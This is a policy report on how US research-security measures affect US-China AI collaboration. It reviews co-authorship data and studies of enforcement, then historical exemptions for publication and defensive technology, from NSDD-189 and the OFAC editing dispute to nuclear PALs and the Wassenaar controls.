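American and Chinese scientists still write more AI papers with each other than with researchers from any other country, but joint papers are a shrinking share of what the two countries publish. Research security policy is probably one cause. Almost all the data ends before 2025, so it reflects criminal investigations, visa refusals and older disclosure rules, but not the 2026 measures against listed partners. There is very little data on alignment research in particular.

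### Joint papers in AI

American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). Ellis's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025) reports that China was also the strongest research partner of the United States, Britain and the EU in data up to 2024.

The yearly number of joint AI papers grew about fourfold between 2010 and 2021, but by only 2.1% in 2021, according to Stanford University's 2023 AI Index. Databases differ on when the number began to fall. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project, found a rise of about 3% in 2021, when joint US-Chinese papers across all fields fell by 5%. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, found a slight decline from a peak in 2019. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) also puts the peak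 in 2019, based on a study of 1.4 million AI papers, led by Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the period since 2022 one of "strategic bifurcation".

The decline is clearer when researchers allow for how much each country publishes. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, does this with a measure called collaboration intensity:

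intensity = C ÷ √(A × B)

Across 74 critical technologies, the intensity of US-Chinese collaboration has fallen almost to its 2005 level. Intensity is the number of joint papers, weighted by how many authors come from each country, divided by the square root of the product of the two countries' total outputs. If the countries publish 1,000 and 4,000 papers and the joint papers count for 100 after weighting, the intensity is 100 ÷ 2,000, or 5%. Americans took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and in just over a quarter by 2024.

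The relative decline in US-Chinese collaboration on AI may have begun before the restrictions. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) examines about two million AI papers in OpenAlex, a public database. It compares the number of joint papers with the number expected if countries chose partners at random, given how much each collaborates overall. Between 2000 and 2021, US-Chinese papers became more numerous but fell further and further below the expected number.

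Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024. In machine learning, only about 5% of co-author pairs in 2020–24 came from different countries, the lowest figure of the five subfields. US-Chinese work made up about 8% of international collaboration in machine learning, compared with 12.4% across all five. Li, Jin and colleagues suspect that political tension is responsible but didn't test this. The share of machine learning papers with company partners dropped sharply in the same years, so missing affiliations in the data might partly explain both that drop and the low international figures.

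WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* counted 141 papers with authors from both the US and China among 5,290 at the 2025 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. That is just under 3%, about the same share as in 2024.

### Counting joint safety papers

Bucknall and colleagues published what seems to be the only data series on US-Chinese co-authorship in AI safety. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors on American safety papers and stayed ahead through 2022. Most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. The series leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data was incomplete, so it ends before NSF began reviewing applicants' ties to listed institutions.

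The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* has newer figures but doesn't count joint papers. It found 11,829 English-language safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with an American author and 6,772 with a Chinese author. The Chinese total averages more than 90 articles a month, while Concordia AI counted about 15 a month on frontier safety, so the Observatory must define safety much more broadly. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Observatory reports that Chinese authors are less common in safety research than in AI research overall. Research on AI bias shows a similar pattern. *Whose fairness?* (2026) found 389 papers with American authors and 60 with Chinese authors, with collaboration mostly among Western countries.

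Nobody seems to have counted joint papers on alignment or interpretability alone. A researcher could make such a count from conference papers and preprints in five steps:

1. Have two people label a sample of abstracts as alignment, interpretability or neither, then use their labels to check a program that sorts the rest.
2. Take affiliations from the papers themselves, because databases often miss them, and count American companies' laboratories in China separately.
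3. Record whether each Chinese institution was on a restricted-party list when the authors submitted the paper.
4. Record which American funders the paper acknowledges.
5. Make the same count for American papers with British or Singaporean partners.

If federally funded papers with listed partners became rarer after NSF's ban while privately funded ones didn't, the ban would be the likely reason. But the numbers might be too small to tell, since a fall from 40 joint papers one year to 30 the next could easily be chance.

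### The China Initiative and the NIH investigations

The US Justice Department started the China Initiative in 2018 to counter economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. It also prosecuted academics, mostly for failing to disclose Chinese ties on grant applications. Several of those cases collapsed, and the department ended the programme in 2022. ASPI reports that some members of Congress want to revive it.

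NIH, the largest public funder of American medical research, began its own investigations in August 2018. By July 2021 they had involved at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and about 90% of the cases concerned China. Some scientists lost their grants or their jobs.

Two large studies compare American scientists who had collaborators in China with those whose foreign collaborators were elsewhere. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) covers the life sciences, where the NIH investigations took place. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers science and engineering more broadly. A third study, *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), surveyed academics of Chinese descent in the United States.

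| | Jia and colleagues | Li, Ma and colleagues | *Caught in the Crossfire* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists studied | 35,140 with at least one paper with China-based co-authors in 2010–14 | 6,926 grant holders with at least three such papers in 2009–13 | About 1,300 academics of Chinese descent |
| Comparison group | 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries | 13,685 similar grant holders whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries | None |
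| Main result | 2% fewer papers and 10% fewer citations after 2018 | 17.5% less federal funding a year after 2018 | 45% of past federal grant winners wanted to avoid applying again; 61% had thought about leaving the country |

Jia and colleagues found that scientists with Chinese ties published slightly fewer papers than before, but saw a much larger drop in citations to those papers. The work may have become less important, perhaps because the scientists had lost good partners or changed subjects. Chinese researchers might also have paid less attention to it, which would lower citations without making the research worse. Several of the 12 scientists interviewed said they had become less willing to start projects with Chinese partners. The projects they didn't start would mostly affect papers published after the study ended in 2021.

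Li, Ma and colleagues also found that 8% of the scientists with Chinese ties had stopped publishing by the end of 2021, compared with 5% of the others. The losses were concentrated in fields such as engineering and computing. Many of those who kept publishing moved to new topics. Changing topics protected their funding in less sensitive fields, but not in the most exposed ones, such as nanotechnology and electronics. It also gave little protection to junior scientists or those of Asian descent.

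The fall in federal funding doesn't show that agencies turned these scientists down more often, because some may have stopped applying. The survey supports this explanation, especially among engineers and computer scientists. But it has no comparison group, and frightened academics may have been more likely to answer it. Those who said they were thinking about leaving also may not leave.

None of these studies measures alignment research. They are better evidence about enforcement than about lists, because the investigations affected scientists whose work with China was often legal. "Everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side," a computer science professor at an American public university told The Wire China in 2026, four years after the China Initiative ended.

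### Other explanations for the decline

The growth of China's research output explains much of the fall in shares. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's safety data, Chinese output rose by 365% between 2019 and 2024 and American output by 66%. The number of joint safety papers would have had to grow by a factor of √(4.65 × 1.66), or about 2.8, to keep collaboration intensity the same. Intensity could fall by half even if no scientist ended a partnership.

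Chinese scientists also depend less on American leadership than they used to. A study described in Physics World used machine learning to estimate who led each international project. It found 4,429 Chinese scientists who had probably led US-Chinese work in 2010–12, and 12,714 in 2023.

Americans' share of China's international work fell from almost half to about a quarter, so Chinese scientists must have moved toward other partners. Growth in China's domestic research can't explain the drop, because the calculation excludes papers written entirely in China. ASPI mentions Pakistan and Saudi Arabia as partners, and attributes the change both to Western caution and to deliberate Chinese outreach.

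Some accounts rule out the pandemic too readily as a cause of the decline. If joint work peaked in 2019, it began to fall in 2020, when travel stopped. AI collaborations between most other countries also fell slightly around then, according to Stanford HAI. China reopened its borders only in 2023, so its partnerships probably suffered more than most.

Two findings suggest that something had changed before the pandemic. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) dates the drop in US-Chinese work to 2019 and finds a smaller drop in China's work with Europe. Jia and colleagues also find that their two groups diverged in 2019. Neither group could visit its foreign partners in 2020, so the pandemic alone would explain the gap only if it harmed work with China more. It may well have done so later, but it can't explain why the groups had already diverged in 2019.

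Company secrecy could matter a good deal in AI, because a laboratory that stops publishing its methods also stops producing joint papers, whoever its partners are. Li, Jin and colleagues found that company researchers took part in 11.4% of machine learning papers in 2020–24, a steep fall from earlier periods. They think the share fell because companies had built their own research teams and needed universities less. In computer vision, however, company participation rose quickly. Secrecy might therefore explain some of the decline in machine learning but probably not the decline across 74 technologies. Nobody has measured how many US-Chinese papers secrecy has prevented.

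### A fall in every field

Caroline Wagner, who also co-wrote the Quincy guidelines, argues in *The Securitization of Science* (2026) that research security rules have influenced collaboration less than many people assume. She reasons that rules aimed at sensitive technology should reduce joint work most in sensitive fields, and she tested this using Scopus, a large publications database.

The share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell between 2018 and 2022 in all 20 fields Wagner could analyse. It fell least in engineering, by 2.7 percentage points, and most in psychology, by 17.3 points. Computer science, physics and materials science were also among the fields with the smallest falls. Wagner concludes that the main cause was system-wide, with China's domestic research growing faster than its international research. Her totals support this. Chinese papers with foreign co-authors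 rose from about 140,000 in 2018 to 230,000 in 2025, while their share of all Chinese papers fell from 23% to 18%.

The argument is a good reason not to treat a falling share as proof that scientists are withdrawing. It is weaker as evidence about American rules, because Wagner counts China's partners in every country. If Chinese computer scientists replaced partners in California with partners in Riyadh, her figures would not change, so the field could have lost many American partnerships and still look resilient.

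The American measures also applied broadly across fields. Disclosure duties covered psychologists as well as physicists, and the China Initiative frightened people in many departments. A general fear of working with China would cause joint research to fall in every field, as would China's growth. Wagner says her data can't separate the two causes or detect partnerships that fear prevented from starting. For example, the data wouldn't show it if the professor in the hypothetical project had decided never to email her colleague in Beijing.

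It's also unclear why psychology fell so much more than engineering. Wagner suggests that scientists gave up their least valuable partnerships and kept the ones at the frontier of research. This is plausible, but she didn't measure the partnerships' value. Faster growth in Chinese psychology could also explain the difference.

She also looked for signs that computer scientists had begun describing their work in safer terms. In a sample of papers with Chinese authors, the word "malware" became 83% less frequent after 2018, compared with an 11% drop in computer science worldwide. But "drone" and "adversarial" became several times more common, and security-related words as a group increased faster in the Chinese papers than elsewhere. Because the sample included papers with no foreign authors, it is weak evidence that scientists changed their wording to protect international projects.

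### Papers, people and knowledge

Critics of the restrictions often treat lost papers, lost people and lost knowledge as one cost, but the evidence for each is different.

The best evidence is on joint US-Chinese papers, which have declined relative to both countries' output. Studies of individual scientists make it likely that American policy contributed to the decline. How much science has been lost as a result is uncertain. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* found that joint AI papers have more influence than others, but this may be partly because successful scientists are more likely to have foreign partners. In Jia and colleagues' data, scientists with Chinese ties were already publishing about twice as much as the comparison group before 2019.

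Joint papers can also keep appearing for some time after funding is cut. ASPI reports that Britain's national research funder spent £112 million on joint projects with China in 2016 and only £400,000 in 2022. Over the same period, British-Chinese collaboration levelled off but didn't clearly fall. A ban on joint work would probably reduce collaboration faster than a funding cut, since it applies to the partnership itself.

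Most established Chinese researchers have stayed in America. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions and had papers at NeurIPS in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten worked in China. But a few departures can matter a great deal. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which now releases some of the strongest open-weight models.

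Fewer new researchers seem to be arriving. Chinese institutions employed 11% of the sampled NeurIPS authors in 2019 and 28% in 2022, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. The professor who spoke to The Wire China said his department now struggles to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Visa rules are one likely reason, but better jobs and laboratories in China are another. Sheehan and Zhuang note that China offered few opportunities for frontier AI research five or ten years earlier. For alignment, losing students could be more serious than losing co-authors, because students do many of the experiments and may stay for decades.

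The evidence is weakest on whether the restrictions have left each side knowing less about what the other is doing. Gallo and colleagues found that American and Chinese AI researchers cited each other less than expected, and that this gap widened between 2000 and 2021. But published work and models still move easily between the two countries. Alibaba's Qwen model appears in 63 NeurIPS 2025 papers by authors from American organisations, according to WIRED's analysis.

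Researchers are more likely to have lost access to unpublished work, such as failed experiments and early results, than to published papers. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that colleagues worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. Talks are one of the main ways researchers hear about unfinished work. No study has measured this loss, in safety research or in any other field.

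Researchers could start by measuring whether American safety papers now take longer to cite new Chinese methods, and whether the same is true in reverse. They could also look for pairs of teams that solved the same problem separately. The Chinese project on switching off hazardous parts of a model may be an example, since it resembled work by AE Studio and Anthropic. If the two were as similar as they looked, at least one team spent months on work that talking to the other might have shortened.

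## Past exemptions for publication and basic research

The United States has exempted scientific publication and basic research from security rules several times, which gives some evidence of how an exemption for alignment research might work. These exemptions have protected finished papers well, but they have been less reliable in protecting the joint work behind them. Scientific organisations have also sometimes restricted foreign colleagues more than the law required, mostly because they were afraid of breaking it.

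### The 1985 directive

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from open science, and they used export controls to restrict unclassified research. In August 1982, more than 100 papers were withdrawn from an optics conference in San Diego shortly before it began, after the Defense Department objected.

Universities wanted the government not to restrict unclassified research, and a National Academy of Sciences study sponsored by the Defense Department and NSF gave them useful evidence that year. The study panel found that the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of American technology, but that little of it had come through universities or open scientific communication.

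President Reagan then issued NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), which told agencies to classify research or leave it open. It applies to federally funded basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. An agency should decide whether to classify such research before awarding the grant. If it doesn't classify the research, it may not restrict how scientists conduct or report it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

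An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, warned that the directive and its cover memo contained a loophole. The exception for statutes is a large one. Export-control law is a statute, and Congress can restrict unclassified research by passing another, as H.R. 8901 would do. A president can also drop the directive without asking Congress, but officials have reaffirmed it several times. The National Academies mention reaffirmations by Condoleezza Rice, as national security adviser after the September 11 attacks, and Ashton Carter, as a senior Pentagon official.

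OMB's proposed ban on foreign collaborations and NSF's planned ban on listed partners are hard to reconcile with the directive, because both restrict the conduct of unclassified research and neither is a statute. OMB (2026) relies partly on a law that lets it set financial management policy for the government. AAU argues that OMB appears to be exceeding its authority, since Congress applied the Wolf Amendment only to NASA and the White House science office. A university that sued would probably need an argument like AAU's, because presidential directives don't usually give anyone a right to sue.

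### What the fundamental research exclusion covers

Export regulations protect researchers more firmly, because BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* makes the exclusion a binding rule. The exclusion does not apply if a sponsor can veto publication, but a sponsor may review a draft to remove confidential information it supplied, or to protect a patent if the review causes only a temporary delay. An AI company that lets a university team study a closed model can therefore check the paper for trade secrets, but cannot remove an embarrassing finding.

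Zhang reports that Stand Up for Science argues the ban on foreign partners in OMB's proposal would disqualify grant-funded research from the exclusion. This claim seems too strong for teams that obey the ban. BIS lists "restrictions on participation of non-U.S. citizens or other categories of persons" as an example of a national security control, but government-funded research under such a control still qualifies if the team has met the government's conditions and is free to publish.

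A team that broke the ban could also violate export controls. Suppose the professor in the hypothetical project wrongly decided that her partner's institute was independent of the Chinese state. She would have broken the terms of her grant, and because she hadn't met the government's conditions, she might also have lost the exclusion. Emailing him unpublished code could then be an unlicensed export if his institute was on the Entity List. The State Department's separate rules for weapons technology are stricter, since some government controls on access end the exclusion there entirely, but those rules rarely apply to alignment research.

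This may never happen, because OMB's rule is still blocked and NSF has shelved its plan to match it (van Deelen, 2026, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*).

Even under the present rules, universities have had trouble using the exclusion. In September 2020 the Association of University Export Control Officers told the Defense Department that poor understanding of export controls was delaying research and sometimes preventing it, according to Export Compliance Daily (2020). The association relied on its members' experience, so how common the problem was is unclear. Agencies have added to the problem by asking universities to accept limits on publication or foreign staff in unclassified projects, which NSDD-189 was supposed to prevent.

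AAU expects OMB's vague definitions to cause more "overcompliance". It asked for a consolidated list of barred partners and a "safe harbor" that would protect a university if a partner was added to the list after the university had checked that partner. Both would make it less risky for a research office to approve a lawful project.

### Editing papers from Iran

In 2003, US sanctions barred Americans from providing most services to people in Iran, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. But since 1988, the Berman Amendment has stopped presidents from using sanctions to block trade in information, such as books, films and journal articles.

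The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces sanctions, interpreted this exemption to exclude works "not fully created and in existence" when the parties made their deal, as well as substantive improvements to a work. An American journal could therefore print an Iranian author's finished article, but might break the law by substantively editing it.

IEEE, a professional society for engineers that published nearly 100 journals, tried to pay for a conference venue in Tehran and found that the payment would violate sanctions, according to Physics Today's *US Government Backs Off From Imposing Restrictions on Publishers* (2004). It then started asking what else might violate them. While it looked into this, it sent Iranian papers out for peer review but printed them unedited, about 30 in a year. It also suspended most benefits for members in sanctioned countries, including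 IEEE email addresses and conference discounts. Most of its roughly 1,800 members in Iran left. Other American publishers mostly kept editing as usual because they thought the law already allowed it.

In September 2003 OFAC told IEEE that it needed a licence to edit papers from Iran. Suber (2003) reported that the prohibited services included correcting grammar and "reordering of paragraphs or sentences". In theory, an editor who corrected an Iranian engineer's punctuation could go to prison. Berman wrote to OFAC that its interpretation was "patently absurd", because such editing was integral to how journals ensured quality.

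OFAC (2004) changed its position in April, deciding that copy editing and IEEE's form of peer review were exempt. A reviewer could tell an Iranian author to collect more data or correct the analysis, since the author would choose what to change and do the work. But an American who worked with an Iranian scholar closely enough to become a co-author would be exporting a prohibited service.

Publishers thought this was still too narrow. PEN America objected in *First Amendment problems remain in wake of latest OFAC pronouncement* that OFAC had approved one publisher's methods, leaving publishers with different methods at risk of prosecution. Treasury officials said they also meant the letter to guide other publishers, according to the American Historical Association. That September, PEN and several publishers' groups sued. Shirin Ebadi, an Iranian lawyer and 2003 Nobel Peace Prize winner who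 wanted to publish a memoir in the United States, also sued.

In December 2004, before a court had decided the case, OFAC issued a general licence allowing Americans to co-write and substantively edit publications with people in Iran, Cuba and Sudan. A general licence permits a category of activity without anyone having to apply, so it works much like an exemption, although OFAC can withdraw it. This one didn't cover work with those countries' governments, but OFAC chose not to count universities and research institutions as part of the government. OMB's 2026 proposal makes no such distinction, so it would cover Tsinghua.

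IEEE had resumed normal editing in April 2004, but took longer to resolve its other restrictions. OFAC (2005) replied to IEEE's questions about five kinds of membership activity in May 2005, more than nine months after it first asked. Many universities have also remained cautious, telling their staff that the general licence lets them write a paper with an Iranian colleague, but that they may need a separate licence for the research it describes.

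### Huawei's reviewers

The US Commerce Department added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019. Within two weeks, IEEE told its journal editors that Huawei employees could no longer review or edit papers, though they could still be members, attend conferences and submit their own work. IEEE was concerned that a manuscript under review might count as unpublished technology, so that showing it to a Huawei engineer would be an export.

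Chinese academics posted IEEE's message online at the end of May. A professor at Peking University resigned from two IEEE editorial boards, and the China Computer Federation suspended its cooperation with IEEE's communications society.

IEEE didn't need a new exemption, because since 2016 export regulations have treated a manuscript as published when its authors send it to a journal's reviewers intending to make it public. Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information* likewise lists certain submissions for publication as generally outside the EAR. IEEE asked the Commerce Department to clarify the rules, then lifted the restriction on 2 June. It said it had wanted to protect its volunteers and members from legal risk.

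The restriction on Huawei employees reviewing papers ended within days. The government confirmed in 2019 that the law was looser than IEEE had feared, but when asked in 2003 it had given a stricter answer than most publishers thought the law required. An organisation can't be sure which kind of answer it will get, so some may prefer not to ask.

### NeurIPS and the wrong list

The foundation that runs NeurIPS is based in California, so it has to follow US sanctions. Until 2026, it banned submissions only from parties on the Treasury's main sanctions list, which the government often uses against militants and drug traffickers, according to a Reuters report by Baptista.

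On 23 March 2026 the organisers published a handbook that linked to a government database of many more sanctioned parties. The Wire China reports that these parties and their collaborators would apparently have been unable to take part. The database included Huawei and the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. All three are on a separate Treasury list that stops Americans from trading their shares but does not restrict reviewing their papers. An American academic who had written a paper with a Huawei engineer could also have been excluded.

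Chinese scientists asked NeurIPS to restore its old policy. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation for science and technology professionals, said it would stop funding members' trips to the conference. It would also stop counting NeurIPS papers as research output for its funding programmes, although Chinese academic societies could still recognise their academic impact, according to Reuters. The China Computer Federation called for a boycott.

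The organisers reversed the policy later that day. NeurIPS (2026) blamed "miscommunication between the NeurIPS Foundation and our legal team" and apologised for the alarm it had caused. It said that it had never intended to go beyond its legal obligations and that its corrected policy was consistent with those of IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), another large publisher. The announcement came soon after the boycott, but researchers elsewhere had also complained, so the boycott may not have been the main reason for the change.

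The apology didn't end the dispute in China. In April, The Wire China reported that CAST still wouldn't count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 when assessing scientists' work. A Chinese scientist who had previously helped to run the conference's review process said that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. Some scientists had also turned down invitations to help oversee reviews. National bodies had begun asking the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those conferences more competitive.

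These accounts come from a few people, and Chinese scientists didn't withdraw altogether. The 2026 organising committee includes staff from Peking University and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The number of Chinese papers at the conference, which opens in Sydney on 6 December, will be a better test of the policy's effect. In 2025, China overtook the United States in papers presented, and Tsinghua replaced Google as the largest contributor. A sharp fall from that level would suggest that the mistaken policy, which lasted four days, did the conference considerable harm.

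### Why organisations restrict too much

An organisation that breaks sanctions or export law may face heavy fines, while one that excludes someone unnecessarily usually faces complaints, so its lawyers have good reason to recommend stricter rules than the law requires. A clear exemption reduces the legal risk of including people, but it doesn't require a private journal or conference to include them. IEEE's rule on reviewers and the NeurIPS handbook both restricted people whom the law already allowed to take part.

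Chinese computer scientists can put much more pressure on publishers than Iranian engineers could. IEEE published about 30 papers a year from Iran, and the dispute over editing them lasted more than a year after OFAC's first letter. In 2025, about 40% of ACM's 40,000 articles had corresponding authors based in China, twice the share in 2020. A publisher would lose much of its business without them. The law also supported the Chinese scientists' position in 2019 and 2026, which must have made it easier for publishers to back down.

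Individual projects rarely attract that kind of attention. If a university's research office wrongly tells the professor to drop her colleague, no federation will call a boycott, and she may not know the advice was wrong. Such a mistake is probably harder to correct than one in a conference's published policy.

### Papers and the work behind them

The exemptions also differ in how early they protect a project. The table compares the export rules for a partner on the Entity List with the sanctions on Iran after OFAC's two decisions in 2004.

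| Stage | Export rules, listed partner | Iran, April 2004 | Iran, December 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending equipment | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Doing research together | Allowed if the team intends to publish | Licence needed | Licence may be needed |
| Writing the paper together | Allowed if the team intends to publish | Licence needed | Allowed |
| Peer review and copy editing | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
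| Distributing the finished paper | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The fundamental research exclusion is the most useful of these for joint science because it protects drafts, code and conversations as well as papers. Under the April 2004 ruling, the professor could have reviewed her colleague's paper and pointed out its mistakes, but she could not have helped him fix them as a co-author. An exemption for alignment "findings" could also fail to protect collaboration if it covered only completed results. American law already does not restrict published results, so researchers would gain little from such an exemption.

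The exclusion still depends on an intention to publish, which causes a problem for safety work that researchers think is too dangerous to release. Under BIS's rule, results can become subject to export controls once a team decides to keep them restricted. Suppose the professor's team finds a way to switch off a model's refusals. She decides to keep the code private but wants her colleague at Beihang to check it. She would not need a licence to post the code online for anyone to download, but she would probably need one to send it only to him.

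## Past exemptions for safety and defensive technology

Governments have sometimes let rivals have protective knowledge that wasn't part of open science. The United States did this with coded locks for nuclear weapons and later with warnings about software flaws. It has also relaxed its rules on working with Chinese partners for technical standards and lunar samples, which aren't safety technology but raise similar legal problems.

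### Coded locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating unless someone enters the right code. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons in Europe. That December, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a public speech in Michigan, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. A rogue Soviet officer could have started a war that killed millions of Americans, so locks on Soviet weapons would protect the United States too.

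This took six months and needed no formal exemption, because McNaughton explained the idea of the lock without revealing the design. The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks, though it is unclear how much the American example influenced it.

In the early 1980s, China asked the United States for help with permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, brought the request back from a private visit to China's nuclear test site. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, reports that Energy Department officials refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty forbade such help. Their legal argument looks weak, because the treaty's ban on assistance is meant to prevent new nuclear powers. The treaty counts any country that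 tested a weapon before 1967 as an existing nuclear power, and China had tested one in 1964. By 1994, Hecker and his colleagues suspected that China had got help with PALs from Russia.

Pakistan first tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a more serious obstacle there. After the September 11 attacks, the United States spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its weapons, the New York Times reported in 2007, but it did not share permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use. American officials worried that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. Pakistani officials reportedly feared that American locks would contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

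RAND thinks earlier contact between experts helped the United States share permissive action links (PALs) with the Soviet Union, and that a lack of contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan. It therefore recommends building relationships with Chinese AI specialists now. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) that rivals can share a simple safety idea without revealing much, but that sharing complex technology takes long exchanges between specialists who trust each other. Later PALs were built deep into the nuclear warhead, so explaining them fully could have revealed how the warhead worked.

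Hecker's history suggests that personal contact between scientists isn't enough to get their governments to cooperate. American and Chinese weapons scientists had been visiting each other for more than a decade by 1994, and their governments still didn't cooperate on permissive action links (PALs).

### The laboratory exchanges and the Cox Report

The United States and China cooperated on guarding nuclear material. In July 1994, about 14 years after Agnew's first visit, the State Department approved exchanges between the American weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. Hecker, who then ran Los Alamos, had lobbied for them with support from Charles Curtis, a senior Energy Department official. The American scientists believed Chinese warheads lacked some basic safety features, such as a design that prevents a nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive goes off by accident.

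Hecker wanted the programme to include basic science and warhead safety. The State Department limited it at first to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material, and officials from six parts of the government supervised it. Joint projects began in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating equipment for guarding and tracking nuclear material.

The programme collapsed the following year. In January 1999 a House committee led by Christopher Cox issued a report, at first classified, which concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced warheads. In March the New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, though he later pleaded guilty to mishandling restricted information. American agencies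 and Congress discouraged contact with the Chinese laboratories, and China's government ended all contact with the American ones.

China had obtained some secrets. A government panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah found that espionage had probably sped up parts of China's weapons work, although China more likely used the information in its own designs than copied American warheads. But the main evidence of theft came from an informant who approached the CIA in 1995, two years before the first joint project, so those projects can't have been the source, though earlier visits could have been. The panel recommended a separate assessment of the value of the laboratory contacts. According to Hecker, the government ignored this advice.

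Between 2003 and 2006, Linton Brooks, who ran the agency that oversees the American weapons laboratories, tried to restart the exchanges. The general in charge of China's weapons research wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Brooks could get the administration to agree only that it had been legal. The Cox Report had also humiliated the Chinese scientists, because it led many people in China to conclude that the scientists had stolen their best ideas.

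Work with China's civilian nuclear institutes continued, and the United States and China opened a joint training centre near Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, says rivalry has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. NTI held an unofficial dialogue at the centre in July 2026.

Hecker believes that the exchanges made all of China's nuclear sites more secure, although he is less sure how much the weapons complex adopted. He helped create the programme, so he isn't a neutral judge. His account partly supports the House Select Committee on China's argument about skills. He writes that Chinese scientists were more interested in how American laboratories worked than in specific weapons data, and that China later rebuilt its own weapons laboratory along similar lines. He replies that much of the American approach was already public, and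 that the United States lost one of its few views into China's programme, while China's weapons scientists kept working with Russia's.

The approved topics were also of limited interest to the Chinese side. Hu Side, a former head of China's weapons laboratory, told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on nuclear material protection and related subjects. The laboratory mostly wanted to collaborate on basic science, which American officials were more reluctant to allow.

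### Hacking tools and the people who fix flaws

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that agree on which weapons and dual-use technologies should require export licences. In 2013, when it had 41 members, Britain and France persuaded the others to add certain hacking tools. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) explains that Western companies had been selling surveillance software to repressive governments.

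The new control covered software that operates or communicates with "intrusion software", meaning software that gets past a computer's defences to take data or run someone else's instructions. It also covered technology for developing intrusion software, and this caused trouble for defenders. Researchers who find a flaw often write a short program that exploits it, to prove the flaw is real, and send the program to the company that can fix it. Under the new control, they might need a licence if the company was abroad.

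The exemption for published information didn't solve this problem, because defenders usually keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. The professor in the hypothetical project has the same problem with her code for switching off a model's refusals. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in reporting software flaws, said the control would "interfere with the ability of the Internet to defend itself", according to The Parallax's *Uncertain future for Wassenaar ‘cyberweapons’ agreement under Trump*.

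In May 2015, the Commerce Department proposed American rules that were broader than the Wassenaar text. The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* says the department tried to reassure companies with 32 answers to common questions, but these led to more complaints. Security companies, independent researchers and digital-rights groups all objected. Hewlett-Packard pulled out of running a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal uncertainty. The department withdrew its proposal, and in March 2016 it promised to seek changes to the international control. American negotiators, whose advisers included Moussouris, failed to get those changes in December 2016 but succeeded a year later.

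The 2017 text exempts technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing the flaw with them. Incident response means giving necessary information about an attack to the people responsible for dealing with it. The same program can therefore be exempt when a researcher sends it to a software maker and controlled when she sells it to a police force. Governments kept the right to check that people weren't abusing the exemption.

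Defenders welcomed the change. Virus Bulletin had worried less about the sale of security products than about the rules hindering people from reporting flaws and sharing the tools criminals use to run networks of infected computers (*Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, 2017). Hinck was more cautious because the broad definition of intrusion software remained and could still cover ordinary security products.

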